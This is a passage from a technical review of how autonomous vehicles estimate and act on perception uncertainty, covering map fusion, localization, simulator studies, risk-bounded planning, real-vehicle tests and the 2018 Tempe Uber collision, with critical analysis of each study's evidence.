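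Averaging has a similar drawback. If ten independent views each give a class a probability of 0.7, the combined probability should be 0.9998, but the average is still 0.7. Correia Marques and colleagues therefore trained a system to learn the scaling, weights and fusion rule together. They report that it improved accuracy and calibration on indoor scenes and ran in real time. Independence is still a common assumption. *FUS3DMaps* (2026), for example, combines two map layers by weighting each by its number of observations, using a formula that treats their errors as independent.

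### Street maps and vehicle position in Freiburg

In *uPLAM*, Sirohi, Büscher and Burgard (2024) tested uncertainty-weighted fusion on real streets. Their network labels camera pixels as drivable area, road marking, traffic sign or traffic light, and they use LiDAR points to place these labels in an overhead grid of 10-centimetre cells. The network estimates uncertainty through evidential learning, so the study does not test sampling. A pixel's uncertainty is the number of classes divided by the total evidence.

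A cell's score for a class is the class probability divided by the uncertainty, averaged over all the cell's measurements. Measurements with lower uncertainty therefore count more. Because the score is an average, a hundred identical measurements give the same result as one, and the cell's uncertainty does not depend directly on its return count. Sirohi and colleagues compared this rule with storing only the latest prediction and with adding up log-odds from an ordinary softmax network.

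| Fusion rule | Map mIoU (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest prediction only | 40.9 | 1.5 |
| Log-odds, softmax network | 54.1 | 37.0 |
| Evidence-weighted average | 54.6 | 3.0 |

Weighting barely changed the labels but greatly reduced the map's overconfidence. The two best rules use different networks, and only one of them averages. The study did not test a plain average of softmax probabilities. Judging by the indoor results, averaging may account for much of the improvement.

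The calibration error is also unusual because it defines confidence as one minus the normalised entropy. With four classes, a cell with a probability of 0.9 for one class and the rest split evenly among the other three has a confidence of 0.69. If such cells were right 90% of the time, their probabilities would be perfectly calibrated, but the calibration error would still be 21 points.

The same paper uses uncertainty to locate the car with a particle filter. The filter keeps 100 guesses of the car's position and heading and moves each one according to the car's measured motion. It then scores how well the current observations would match the map from each guess, using the IoU between the observed and mapped classes, and averages the best 20% of the guesses. In the uncertainty-weighted version, each matching cell counts as one divided by its uncertainty, so a cell with uncertainty 0.1 counts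 five times as much as one with 0.5.

| Version, each adding to the one above | Mean position error (m) | Root-mean-square error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| IoU used directly | 0.50 | 1.04 |
| Exponential of the IoU | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Perception uncertainty | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Matching individual signs and lights | 0.18 | 0.35 |

Adding uncertainty reduced the mean error by 8 centimetres, or 29%. All of the improvement was along the direction of travel. The sideways error, which matters most for staying in lane, rose from 4 to 5 centimetres.

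Some of the gain may not depend on which cells are uncertain. The published formula weights the matching cells but not the total they are divided by, so every score rises and the filter gives more weight to its best estimates. The exponential has the same effect, and it reduced the error by 22 centimetres without using uncertainty. Sirohi and colleagues varied the strength of the exponential only in the complete system, so their results do not separate this effect from the benefit of knowing which cells are uncertain. They also simulated the errors in the car's measured motion, and located the car on the same drive they had used to build their published map. A later drive, with parked cars moved and road markings worn, would be a harder test.

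### Detecting failed localization

A car can also use uncertainty to reject a position estimate. Vaghi, Ballardini and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-Aware DNN for Multi-Modal Camera Localization*, tested this with CMRNet, a network that corrects a rough position by comparing the camera image with an image of the LiDAR map as seen from that position. They used 4,541 frames from a KITTI drive that barely overlapped with the training drives. To simulate rough starting positions, they added random shifts of up to 2 metres along each axis and random rotations of up to 10 degrees about each axis.

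The paper compares 30 dropout runs, an ensemble of five networks and an evidential version. Position and rotation each had their own uncertainty threshold, set so that 15% of frames exceeded it. According to the paper, a frame was discarded only if it exceeded both thresholds, but that rule could discard at most 15% of the frames. The reported share of discarded frames, 22% to 27%, is consistent with discarding a frame that exceeded either threshold. The last column of the table is calculated from the published averages.

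| Method | Frames discarded | Mean error, all frames (m) | Mean error, kept (m) | Mean error, discarded (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 1,235 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Ensemble | 1,122 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Evidential | 999 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

Discarding frames according to dropout's uncertainty was little better than discarding them at random, even though dropout was better calibrated than the ensemble for both horizontal position and heading. The ensemble and the evidential network did pick out worse estimates. Vaghi and colleagues report that both methods detected most of the failures on one curve of 125 frames where CMRNet made large errors. They do not define a failure, count how many each method caught over the whole drive, or count the good estimates discarded.

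The averages still show that the evidential network discarded many usable estimates. Errors cannot be negative, so if the 999 discarded frames had a mean error of 0.90 metres, at least half had errors below 1.8 metres. The rough starting positions had a mean error of 1.82 metres. If the car had used the starting position for every discarded frame, its mean error over the whole drive would have risen from 0.65 to about 0.85 metres. Discarding estimates would then be worthwhile only if it prevented rare, very large errors, or if the car had a better substitute, such as a prediction from its last reliable position.

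Vaghi's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Deep Learning Methods for Vehicle Localization*, applies an ensemble to an earlier step, finding the car's rough location without satellite positioning. A network turns each LiDAR scan into a list of numbers and searches a database for the mapped place with the most similar list. Separately trained networks produce incompatible lists. A network found the right place 92% of the time when it searched its own database, but only about 1% of the time when it searched another network's. Vaghi therefore trained five networks to imitate a single teacher network, which kept the success rate near 93% whichever network had built the database.

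The disagreement between their lists then served as the uncertainty. As Vaghi removed the most uncertain scans, the success rate on the rest rose, including on datasets unlike the training data, which did not happen with an ordinary ensemble. An older ensemble method that keeps a separate database for each network found the right place slightly more often overall, but its uncertainty was less useful for rejecting errors. These curves, plotted with up to 90% of the scans removed, show that ranking scans by uncertainty is informative, but not how many correct matches the car would lose at a practical threshold.

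### Sharing observations between vehicles

Vehicles can also use uncertainty to decide what to send each other. *Generating Evidential BEV Maps in Continuous Driving Space* (Yuan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes GevBEV, a system in which a car asks its neighbours only for information about areas where its own evidential uncertainty is high. In simulated traffic, this cut messages about the road surface from 388 to 52 kilobytes and messages about vehicles from 395 to 27 kilobytes, while IoU fell by about 2% for the road surface and 4% for vehicles. When the cars shared everything, GevBEV was also more accurate than earlier systems, with an IoU for vehicles of 74.7% against 52.3% for the best earlier LiDAR system. The uncertainty model explains almost none of that lead, because a version without the evidential training or spatial smoothing scored 74.1%.

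*UECP* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, gains accuracy by adding an "uncertainty map" to each message, which increases the message's size by about 0.4%. The map is used to weight what each sender contributes. Yang and colleagues train it to predict where LiDAR returns are sparse, so it is a learned version of the return count. On a dataset of real traffic, average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.7 was 55.9% without a map, 56.5% with the detector's own confidence and 61.1% with the learned map. Using the measured density of returns directly helped nearly as much, giving 60.8%. Yang and colleagues did not test a Bayesian neural network, but one would have to outperform this count to justify its extra computation.

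## Closed-loop tests in driving simulators

In a closed-loop test, the system's decisions change what it sees next. A simulator can therefore show whether braking at a warning avoids a collision, which a recorded drive cannot. But a car that often stops will have fewer collisions even if it stops at random. To test whether the uncertainty helps, an experimenter has to compare the car with one that can also brake but doesn't use the uncertainty, and has to count the unnecessary stops.

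### Warnings before a simulated crash

In an early study, *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) trained a network to steer a car around the track of the Udacity driving simulator. They recorded the network's uncertainty but did not let the car react to it. This end-to-end controller turned each camera image directly into a steering angle, without a separate step for detecting objects. They divided the steering range into 200 classes and ran the network 128 times on each image with dropout on. The car drove at about 15 miles an hour and averaged up to one crash per lap.

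They then compared the uncertainty before crashes with the uncertainty during normal driving. Mutual information was the best predictor of crashes, and it worked best three seconds ahead. The chosen threshold flagged 73% of the moments three seconds before a crash and 28% of the moments in normal driving. Three seconds is plenty of time to stop at this speed, because the car travels 20 metres in that time and could stop in about 3 metres by braking at 7 metres per second squared.

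The false alarms would make such a warning unusable. The simulator sent six images a second, so a false-alarm rate of 28% means about 6,000 false alarms an hour. If 1% of all images came three seconds before a crash, then out of 10,000 images the warning would flag 73 of the 100 pre-crash images and 2,772 of the other 9,900. Fewer than 3% of its alarms would precede a crash.

Even a far better warning would go off too often. A LiDAR that completes ten scans a second makes 36,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% gives 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds on average. Suppose the car responds to each alarm by braking gently from 50 kilometres an hour to a standstill, at 2 metres per second squared, and then speeds up again at the same rate. Braking and speeding up take 14 seconds in total, so on average the next alarm comes before the car is back up to speed. The false-alarm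 rate would have to be below 0.003% to give only one false alarm an hour.

An engineer could require three flagged scans in a row before the system raises an alarm. This would leave about one false alarm every 28 hours if false alarms were independent, but successive scans often share an error, as successive views of a map cell do. If each false alarm lasts two seconds, the 360 flagged scans form 18 separate alarms, and the rule removes none of them. The rule also delays every genuine warning by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 2.8 metres.

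### Safety and confidence as probabilities

In the next study from the same Oxford department, the car did react to its uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with streets, weather and traffic. The controller receives a 64-by-48-pixel greyscale image from a single front camera. It chooses a steering angle on a scale from −1 to 1, in steps of 0.1, and does not control the brakes.

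One study compared three controllers, which used Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Only the last three or four layers of each controller are Bayesian, so the spread of its predictions does not include uncertainty about the features from the earlier layers.

The study defines two probabilities. The first, probabilistic safety, describes a whole drive:

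$$\eta_1=P\big(\omega(k)\in X\ \text{for every step } k \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } T\big).$$

Here $\omega(k)$ is the state of the car and its surroundings at step $k$, and $X$ is the set of safe states, such as those in which the car is inside its lane. A drive counts as unsafe if the car leaves the lane even once. The probability is taken over whatever varies between drives, such as traffic and weather.

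The second probability, real-time decision confidence, describes a single image $o$:

$$\eta_2=P_w\big(|f^w(o)-\pi(o)|\le\epsilon\big).$$

The controller chooses the angle $\pi(o)$, and a network with sampled weights $w$ would choose $f^w(o)$. The quantity $\eta_2$ is the share of sampled networks whose angle is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the controller's.

Suppose a stationary car blocks the lane, and half the sampled networks steer to −0.4 to pass on one side while the other half steer to 0.4. A controller that used the average would choose 0 and drive into the car. No sampled network would be within 0.1 of that decision, so the confidence in it would be zero. The Oxford controller picks the most probable class instead. If it chose −0.4, the confidence would be 0.5, which is still low enough for a warning.

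### The number of samples behind the guarantee

Both probabilities concern events that either happen or do not, so one can estimate each by drawing $n$ samples and counting. For $\eta_1$ a sample is a simulated drive, and for $\eta_2$ it is a set of weights. A Chernoff bound limits the chance that the estimate $\hat\eta$ is off by more than $\theta$:

$$P\big(|\hat\eta-\eta|>\theta\big)\le 2e^{-2n\theta^2}.$$

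To keep this chance at or below $\gamma$, one sets the right-hand side equal to $\gamma$ and solves for $n$. The result is the condition in the study:

$$n>\frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}.$$

With $\theta=\gamma=0.05$, the logarithm of 40 is 3.689 and $2\theta^2$ is 0.005. Their ratio is 737.8, so 738 samples are enough.

| Largest error allowed, $\theta$ | Chance of a larger error, $\gamma$ | Samples needed |
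|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 738 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 1,060 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 18,445 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | About 184 million |

Reducing the margin of error to a fifth takes 25 times as many samples, while making it five times less likely that the error exceeds the margin takes only 44% more. Simulated drives can run in parallel overnight, but decision confidence is harder to compute because the car needs it for every image. At ten images a second and 738 samples per image, the car has to run the network's last layers 7,380 times a second.

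The formula holds for any true probability, so it requires more drives than necessary when crashes are rare. Measuring a crash probability to within one in 10,000 would take 184 million drives. However, about 30,000 drives without a crash would show with 95% confidence that the probability is below one in 10,000.

The guarantee covers only the error from using a limited number of samples, and does not show that the posterior is right. Suppose 60% of the networks in the exact posterior agree with a steering decision, but a mean-field approximation is too narrow and 95% of its networks agree. With 738 samples, the estimate will very probably lie between 90% and 100%, so the car gives no warning. Drawing more samples would only bring the estimate closer to 95%. Similarly, the error margin on an estimate of $\eta_1$ from simulated drives does not include differences between CARLA and a real street.

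The guarantee also applies to one estimate at a time. In an hour with 36,000 images, a $\gamma$ of 0.05 allows 1,800 estimates of decision confidence to be off by more than 0.05, although the actual number would usually be lower.

### Stopping for a parked car

For the collision test, the car started 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. Michelmore and colleagues first let the controllers drive without warnings and observed how the uncertainty changed as the car approached the other vehicle. They then used these observations to set thresholds for three kinds of warning.

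| Decision confidence | Mutual information | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | Up to 0.45 | None |
| 0.7 or more | Above 0.45 | Slow down |
| From 0.6 to 0.7 | Any | Slow down and alert the operator |
| Below 0.6 | Any | Brake and ask the operator to take over |

With variational inference, the warnings raised the controller's estimated safety in unfamiliar conditions from 0.00 to 0.90 (both ±0.05). Nearly every run without the warnings ended in a collision, so the warnings prevented about nine collisions in ten. In the conditions it had trained in, the controller had a safety of 1.00 and never stopped to ask for help.

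The study reports this comparison only for variational inference. For dropout and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, it plots the car's route, coloured by uncertainty, but does not give the share of collisions that the thresholds would have avoided, so the test does not show which method gives the best warning.

The original controller could only steer, so adding the warnings also let the car brake. A rule that stopped the car after 20 metres on any unfamiliar road would have raised safety from 0.00 to 1.00 without detecting anything. The result in familiar conditions shows that the warnings did not simply stop the car everywhere, but a simple check for unfamiliar images would have passed both tests. Separating danger from unfamiliarity would require a test on an unfamiliar road that the controller can handle, where every stop would be a false alarm.

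The absence of stops in familiar conditions is also weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. If the team drove 738 runs of 40 metres, the total distance was under 30 kilometres. Even if the runs were independent, a car that averages one false stop every 10 kilometres could cover that distance without stopping. The two milder warnings could also have slowed the car many times, and the study does not count them.

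### Steering through a roundabout

The second scenario measured safety without any warnings or braking. The car started about 10 metres before a roundabout and had to take the first exit without crossing predefined boundaries. CARLA's built-in autopilot supplied the training drives, all in clear weather at noon. The tests added other weather and times of day.

| Method | Probabilistic safety across all weather |
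|---|---|
| Variational inference | 0.91 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.77 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.58 |

Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training conditions, so someone who tested the controllers only in clear weather would have chosen it. But it failed badly in rain and did worst overall. Its safety score was 0.87 before the team included rain and 0.58 afterwards. If the second figure is an equal average over three kinds of weather, dropout had no safe runs in rain.

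Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is designed to approximate the posterior most closely, was not the safest method either. Michelmore and colleagues attribute this to its wide spread, which took more of its routes over the boundary. The same spread might make it better for a warning system, because it could reveal more situations in which the controller is unreliable, but the roundabout test measures only driving.

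### A limit on collision risk from LiDAR uncertainty

A car can also use uncertainty without an alarm, by keeping further away from objects whose positions are less certain. *Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles by Quantifying Uncertainties* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that does this with LiDAR. Its detector, like Feng and colleagues' first one, estimates epistemic variance from repeated dropout runs and learns the aleatoric variance. The sum of the two gives a standard deviation for each nearby vehicle's position along and across its direction of travel.

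The planner then looks for a path that satisfies a chance constraint, which is an upper limit on the probability of a collision. To calculate that probability quickly, it encloses its own car in a region with four straight edges. A collision requires the other vehicle's centre to be on the inner side of all four edges. The probability of this cannot be higher than the probability for any single edge, so the smallest of the four is an upper bound. If position errors are Gaussian, the bound is

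$$P(\text{collision})\le\min_{i}\ \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d_i}{s_i}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the distance from the estimated centre to edge $i$, counted as positive outside the region, $s_i$ is the standard deviation in that direction, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The region has to allow for the size of the other vehicle as well, because two cars can touch while their centres are still metres apart.

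Suppose the estimated centre lies 1 metre outside the nearest edge. The bound is 0.6% if the standard deviation is 0.4 metres and 10.6% if it is 0.8 metres. The tests used a limit of 5%, so the planner would accept the position in the first case and reject it in the second, where it needs a distance of about 1.3 metres. For several vehicles, the planner adds up the bounds, so ten vehicles at 0.6% each would exceed the limit, although the true combined risk may be lower.

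The risk limit applies to each point along a path, not to the whole path. In one test situation, the risk averaged 0.8% over about 30 points, which adds up to 24%. The true risk is probably lower than this sum, because an error in another car's position affects neighbouring points in the same way. But the risk of the whole manoeuvre can still exceed 5% when a driver sets the limit at 5%.

Li and colleagues compared this planner with one that ignores uncertainty and one that assumes the same position uncertainty for every object. They ran 100 trials in CARLA, covering four moments during lane changes in dense traffic and two during a left turn at a junction without traffic lights. The table shows the share of trials in which each planner found a collision-free path and the average length of its paths to the goal.

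| Situation | Collision-free, no uncertainty | Collision-free, constant uncertainty | Collision-free, detector's uncertainty | Length, constant uncertainty (m) | Length, detector's uncertainty (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane changes, 1 | 79% | 100% | 94% | 47.2 | 39.3 |
| Lane changes, 2 | 80% | 100% | 97% | 36.1 | 35.4 |
| Lane changes, 3 | 86% | 99% | 93% | 38.2 | 36.8 |
| Lane changes, 4 | 90% | 100% | 99% | 34.0 | 33.6 |
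| Left turn, 1 | 93% | 97% | 97% | 21.1 | 20.6 |
| Left turn, 2 | 94% | 97% | 98% | 21.0 | 20.6 |

On average, 87% of the paths were collision-free without uncertainty, 96% with the detector's uncertainty and 99% with constant uncertainty. Most of the safety gain therefore came from keeping some margin around other vehicles, which does not require a Bayesian neural network. Paths were shorter with the detector's uncertainty than with constant uncertainty, by 17% in the first situation and by 1% to 4% in the others. A smaller constant margin might have given a similar balance between safety and length, but the study tested only one constant margin.

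A margin based on the number of LiDAR returns would be another natural baseline for comparison. The detector's position uncertainty rose steadily with distance, and also rose as other vehicles hid more of the target. Distance and occlusion both reduce the number of returns, so a simple formula based on that count might have produced similar margins.

The new planner sets acceleration as well as steering, so it can slow down, and it switches to a fallback manoeuvre if it finds no acceptable path. The planner without uncertainty comes from the same family, but the paper describes the fallback only for the new one. This matters less than in the Oxford test because the results in the table are for the paths proposed at each moment, not for collisions over a completed drive. The paper also gives the share of paths that both avoided collisions and reached the goal. Several of these figures are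 higher than the share that avoided collisions, which is impossible under the paper's definitions, so they are not a sound basis for comparison.

### Drivable areas from camera images

A newer planner uses uncertainty to choose among candidate paths. Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, turn images from several cameras into an overhead map and estimate the aleatoric uncertainty of every pixel. Like the segmentation network that Dreissig and colleagues tested, theirs learns a spread for each class score, and the system averages the class probabilities over samples of those scores. It then adds up the probabilities of the drivable classes to get $p$, the probability that the car can drive there. The safety score of the pixel is

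$$S=p\,(1-H)+0.5\,H,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of $p$ in bits. A pixel with $p=0.9$ has a score of 0.71, and one with $p=0.6$ has a score of 0.50. The lowest score along a candidate path determines how strongly the planner favours it.

Because the entropy depends only on $p$, the formula uses no other information. The score also rises whenever $p$ rises, so it ranks pixels in the same order as the plain probability. The learned uncertainty can still change the ranking through the averaging step that produces $p$. But once the system has calculated $p$, the entropy term only changes how strongly the planner prefers one path over another.

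Ryu and colleagues tested the system on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded real scenes. Its evaluation is non-reactive, meaning other road users do not respond to the car's plan. The car also does not receive new images from the positions it would have reached, so this is not a closed-loop test. The benchmark's score combines collisions, staying on the road, traffic rules, progress and comfort. The table gives results for selected difficult scenes.

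| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Camera network and planner | 59.70 |
| With the overhead map | 66.55 |
| With the map and uncertainty | 69.19 |
| With the map and a lane-keeping term | 67.78 |
| With all three | 69.74 |

The overhead map alone improved the score by 6.9 points. Uncertainty added another 2.6, or 2.0 if the system already had the lane-keeping term. All versions used the same kind of planner to generate candidate paths, so the versions without uncertainty could also choose a slower path. In the version with the lane-keeping term, adding uncertainty lowered the progress score from 84.8 to 83.3 and raised the time-to-collision score from 94.1 to 94.9. Some of the improvement may therefore come from slightly more cautious driving in general. The study does not compare the system with a version that simply drives a little slower.

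### Learning to cross a junction

Uncertainty can also guide training. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions and learns from a reward. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in CARLA to cross junctions that have no traffic lights. The agent receives a camera image and an overhead LiDAR image and chooses how hard to brake or accelerate, while a separate controller steers.

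Several output layers, all fed by the same network, predict the distribution of future rewards. The disagreement between their predictions measures epistemic uncertainty, and the spread of the worst outcomes in their average prediction measures aleatoric uncertainty. When either is high compared with recent values, the agent follows an expert for five steps, then has to act alone for at least five. The expert is CARLA's traffic software, which has access to every vehicle's position. The agent can use it for up to half the training steps, but not during testing.

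| Version | Success, dense traffic | Success, densest traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no expert | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Advice for one step at a time | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Advice for five steps at a time | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Same, with stops at high aleatoric uncertainty | 0.76 | 0.67 |

The ordinary agent could also brake, so the ability to brake does not explain the improvement. But it never had access to the expert. The comparison therefore shows that expert advice helped, but not whether requesting it at uncertain moments added to the benefit. Testing an agent that requested advice at random moments would have settled this. Using the same uncertainty to request advice for one step at a time brought no improvement, so basing requests on uncertainty was not enough on its own.

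The last row shows a direct test of a warning. The car slowed to a stop whenever its aleatoric uncertainty exceeded the 90th percentile from a validation set. In the densest traffic, this raised the success rate by 6.5 percentage points, more than the typical variation between runs. In the lighter traffic, the gain was 2.6 points, which is within that variation.

Unnecessary stops could make the car fail this test, because taking too long to cross counted as a failure, as did crashing or leaving the road. The result is therefore more convincing than that of the Oxford obstacle test, where stopping was always right. Still, Abouelazm and colleagues did not compare the rule with stopping equally often at random, or with stopping before every junction. A 90th-percentile threshold flags about 10% of moments if the test resembles the validation set. At ten decisions a second, that would be 3,600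 flags an hour, which might be acceptable while crossing a busy junction but not on an open road. The warning also relied on aleatoric uncertainty, so the result is not evidence that disagreement between networks detects danger.

### Uncertainty that would change the plan

Many alarms are useless because they concern objects the car will never come near. In *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a car should act on its uncertainty only if resolving it would improve the plan. Their system, SIGMA, uses this principle to decide when to query a large vision-language model on a remote server. The car's own planner handles steering and speed throughout.

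The detector predicts a mean and a variance for the position of each object, in a single run. The planner first makes a cautious plan by enlarging every object to cover its probable positions. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.5 metres in each horizontal direction, the object has to grow by 1.12 metres on every side to cover 95% of cases. The system then samples possible positions for the objects, makes a new plan for each sample and compares the costs. The expected planning gain is

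$$\mathrm{EPG}=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\frac{J(C_{\text{base}})-J(C(\xi))}{J(C_{\text{base}})}\right].$$

Here $J$ is the cost of the best plan for a scene, which rises when the car has to leave its reference path or steer and accelerate more sharply. $C_{\text{base}}$ is the cautious scene, and $C(\xi)$ is the scene with sampled positions $\xi$. The car asks for help only if the expected gain outweighs the cost of the request and the delay, and the answer would arrive in time.

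Suppose the cautious plan has a cost of 100. The detector is very uncertain about a van in a side street, but the best plan costs 100 wherever the van is, so the expected gain is zero. The detector is less uncertain about a crate at the edge of the lane. The car can stay in its lane in 60% of the crate's sampled positions, which lowers the cost to 70, and the cost stays at 100 in the rest. The expected gain, as a fraction of the cautious plan's cost, is $0.6\times0.3=0.18$. A warning based on variance would rank the van first, although only the crate's position affects the drive.

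In CARLA, Chen and colleagues report that their system made half as many unnecessary requests for help as one that asks at fixed intervals. The success rate for reaching the destination rose by more than 6%, and drives with moving obstacles took up to 26% less time. The shorter drives suggest that the gain did not come from extra caution. But a system that asks at fixed intervals ignores uncertainty, so this comparison cannot show that the expected planning gain is a better trigger than ordinary perception uncertainty.

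The same principle could reduce false alarms. If one in 20 of the 360 alarms an hour concerned an object that could change the car's path, limiting alarms to those objects would leave 18 an hour. The formula would need some changes, because it mostly measures how much unnecessary caution adds to the plan's cost. The cautious plan already allows for nearly all the probable positions of each object, so most samples make the drive easier. Samples that make it harder reduce the gain. If the cautious plan had a cost of 100, and a crate's possible positions were equally likely to give a cost of 70 or 130, the expected gain would be zero, even though knowing where the crate is would change the plan.

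Like other warnings attached to detected objects, the calculation also does not account for a pedestrian the detector has missed, so it puts the expected gain from looking again at zero.

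## Evidence from real vehicles, accidents and safety standards

Several teams have estimated uncertainty on real cars, and one used the estimate to control the car's speed. None of these trials measured whether the estimate prevented crashes. Accident and recall records describe real failures, but we can only infer what a warning would have changed.

### A racing car that slows down when unsure

Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, tested their system on a driverless racing car from the Formula Student UK artificial intelligence competition, where coloured cones mark the track. A camera and a LiDAR unit locate the cones, and a planner steers between them. A separate classifier uses only the camera image to sort the track ahead into seven classes: straight, or an easy, medium or hard bend to the left or right.

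The classifier is a random-set neural network, which is not Bayesian. It can assign probability to a group of classes as well as to a single class. For example, it might assign 0.6 to "medium left" and 0.4 to "medium or hard left". Splitting the 0.4 equally between the two classes gives 0.8 for "medium left" and 0.2 for "hard left", with an entropy of 0.72 bits. The car uses this entropy to scale down the planner's speed command.

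| Entropy | Speed, as a share of the planner's request |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 or more | 0% (throttle cut) |

These thresholds are very high. The maximum entropy for seven classes is 2.81 bits, reached when all seven are equally likely. (The paper gives one entropy in nats, but seven classes cannot exceed 1.95 nats, so the thresholds must be in bits.) An entropy of 2.2 bits is about what four or five equally likely classes would produce. If the network gave hard left and hard right a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy would be only 1 bit, and the car would continue at full speed. The planner would still steer by the cones, which limits the danger.

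The entropy also did not reflect how serious an error was. On test images, hard right bends that the network misclassified as easy left bends had an average entropy of 2.31, while those it misclassified as medium right bends averaged 2.45. At those values, the rule would cut the speed by 20% when the network predicted the wrong direction and by 40% when it only underestimated how sharp the bend was.

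Manchingal and colleagues show the requested speeds for two drives. On a regular course, the scaled speed stayed close to the planner's requested speed for the first 35 seconds, then dropped in the more complex bends, sometimes almost to zero. On a course with fallen and randomly placed cones, the entropy often exceeded 2.6, and the system repeatedly commanded the car to slow almost to a stop. The system thus responded to confusing layouts in real time. But Manchingal and colleagues do not report how often the car left the track or hit a cone, or compare it with a car that simply drove more slowly. Some of the near-stops on the regular course may have been false alarms.

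The comparison with a Bayesian neural network took place offline. That network used a Laplace bridge, which converts a Gaussian approximation of the uncertainty directly into a distribution over class probabilities. Of 184 test images, the random-set network classified 139 correctly, an ordinary network 125 and the Bayesian one 104. On 268 deliberately confusing images, the random-set network's entropy rose most clearly, though the paper shows this only in a plot of the distributions.

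This is weak evidence against Bayesian methods in general. The networks trained on only 588 images, after the team set aside others for validation, and the lead over the ordinary network was 14 test images. The images came from recordings sampled five times a second. If neighbouring frames were in both the training and test sets, the accuracies are also too high.

### Sharing the steering with a human

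In *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control*, Amini, Soleimany and colleagues (2018) trained a Bayesian neural network to predict from one camera image how sharply a car should turn. They used more than seven hours of driving data, which they collected in a Toyota Prius on various roads and in various weather.

They estimated uncertainty with a form of Monte Carlo dropout that removes whole feature maps, each of which is the grid of outputs from one filter in the network. Ordinary dropout removes single units, which may change little because neighbouring outputs often contain nearly the same information. Amini and colleagues report that their models ran in real time on the car's computer, but do not give the number of dropout runs per image.

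The variance was higher on tighter bends, which were also rarer in the data. Amini and colleagues treat this as a sign that the uncertainty works as expected. It also means that counting the training examples with a similar steering angle might have given much the same warning.

They propose blending the network's steering command $u_N$ with the human's command $u_H$:

$$u=(1-\sigma)\,u_N+\sigma\,u_H,\qquad \sigma=\kappa\,\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x).$$

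The engineer chooses $\kappa$, which determines how quickly control passes to the human as the variance rises. If $\sigma$ is 0.25, the human's command has a quarter of the weight. The published formula does not limit $\sigma$ to 1, so a very high variance would give the network's command a negative weight. Capping $\sigma$ at 1 would fix that, but blending has the same problem as averaging the steering angles of sampled networks. If one command steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the combined command can steer straight into it.

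The formula also assumes the human is already paying attention and steering. Amini and colleagues do not report any drive in which a person took over because the network was uncertain.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes road tests of a human-driven vehicle with LiDAR, radar and a camera. In one test, the car approached a stop sign at about 10 miles an hour while a person partly blocked its view of the sign. The perception system's confidence fluctuated, as it had in the team's simulations. This suggests that the simulated instability also occurs on real roads, but the car did not act on its confidence, so the test does not show whether a warning would help.

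### The collision in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in autonomous mode struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the car's software had classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
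| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software failed at both perception and prediction. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever its classification of her changed, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it did not recognise that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It could anticipate a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk only if it tracked her consistently as a pedestrian.

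The car's emergency response also failed. When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay to prevent false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres. By the end of the delay, the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking system to avoid possible radar interference. The operator was streaming a television show and looked up only about one second before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour.

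The NTSB's record does not show whether an uncertainty warning would have prevented the collision. It gives the chosen classes but not their probabilities, so we cannot tell whether sampled networks would have disagreed. The repeated changes suggest that the classification was uncertain, but a network can also assign different labels in successive scans, each with high confidence. Counting label changes would have detected the instability without any probabilities. The third change came between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact.

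Automatic braking 2.6 seconds before impact could have stopped the car in time. The car was then about 48 metres from the collision point. It needed about 42 metres to stop under Uber's limits on automatic braking, which capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly it could build up. Braking 1.5 seconds before impact would have been too late.

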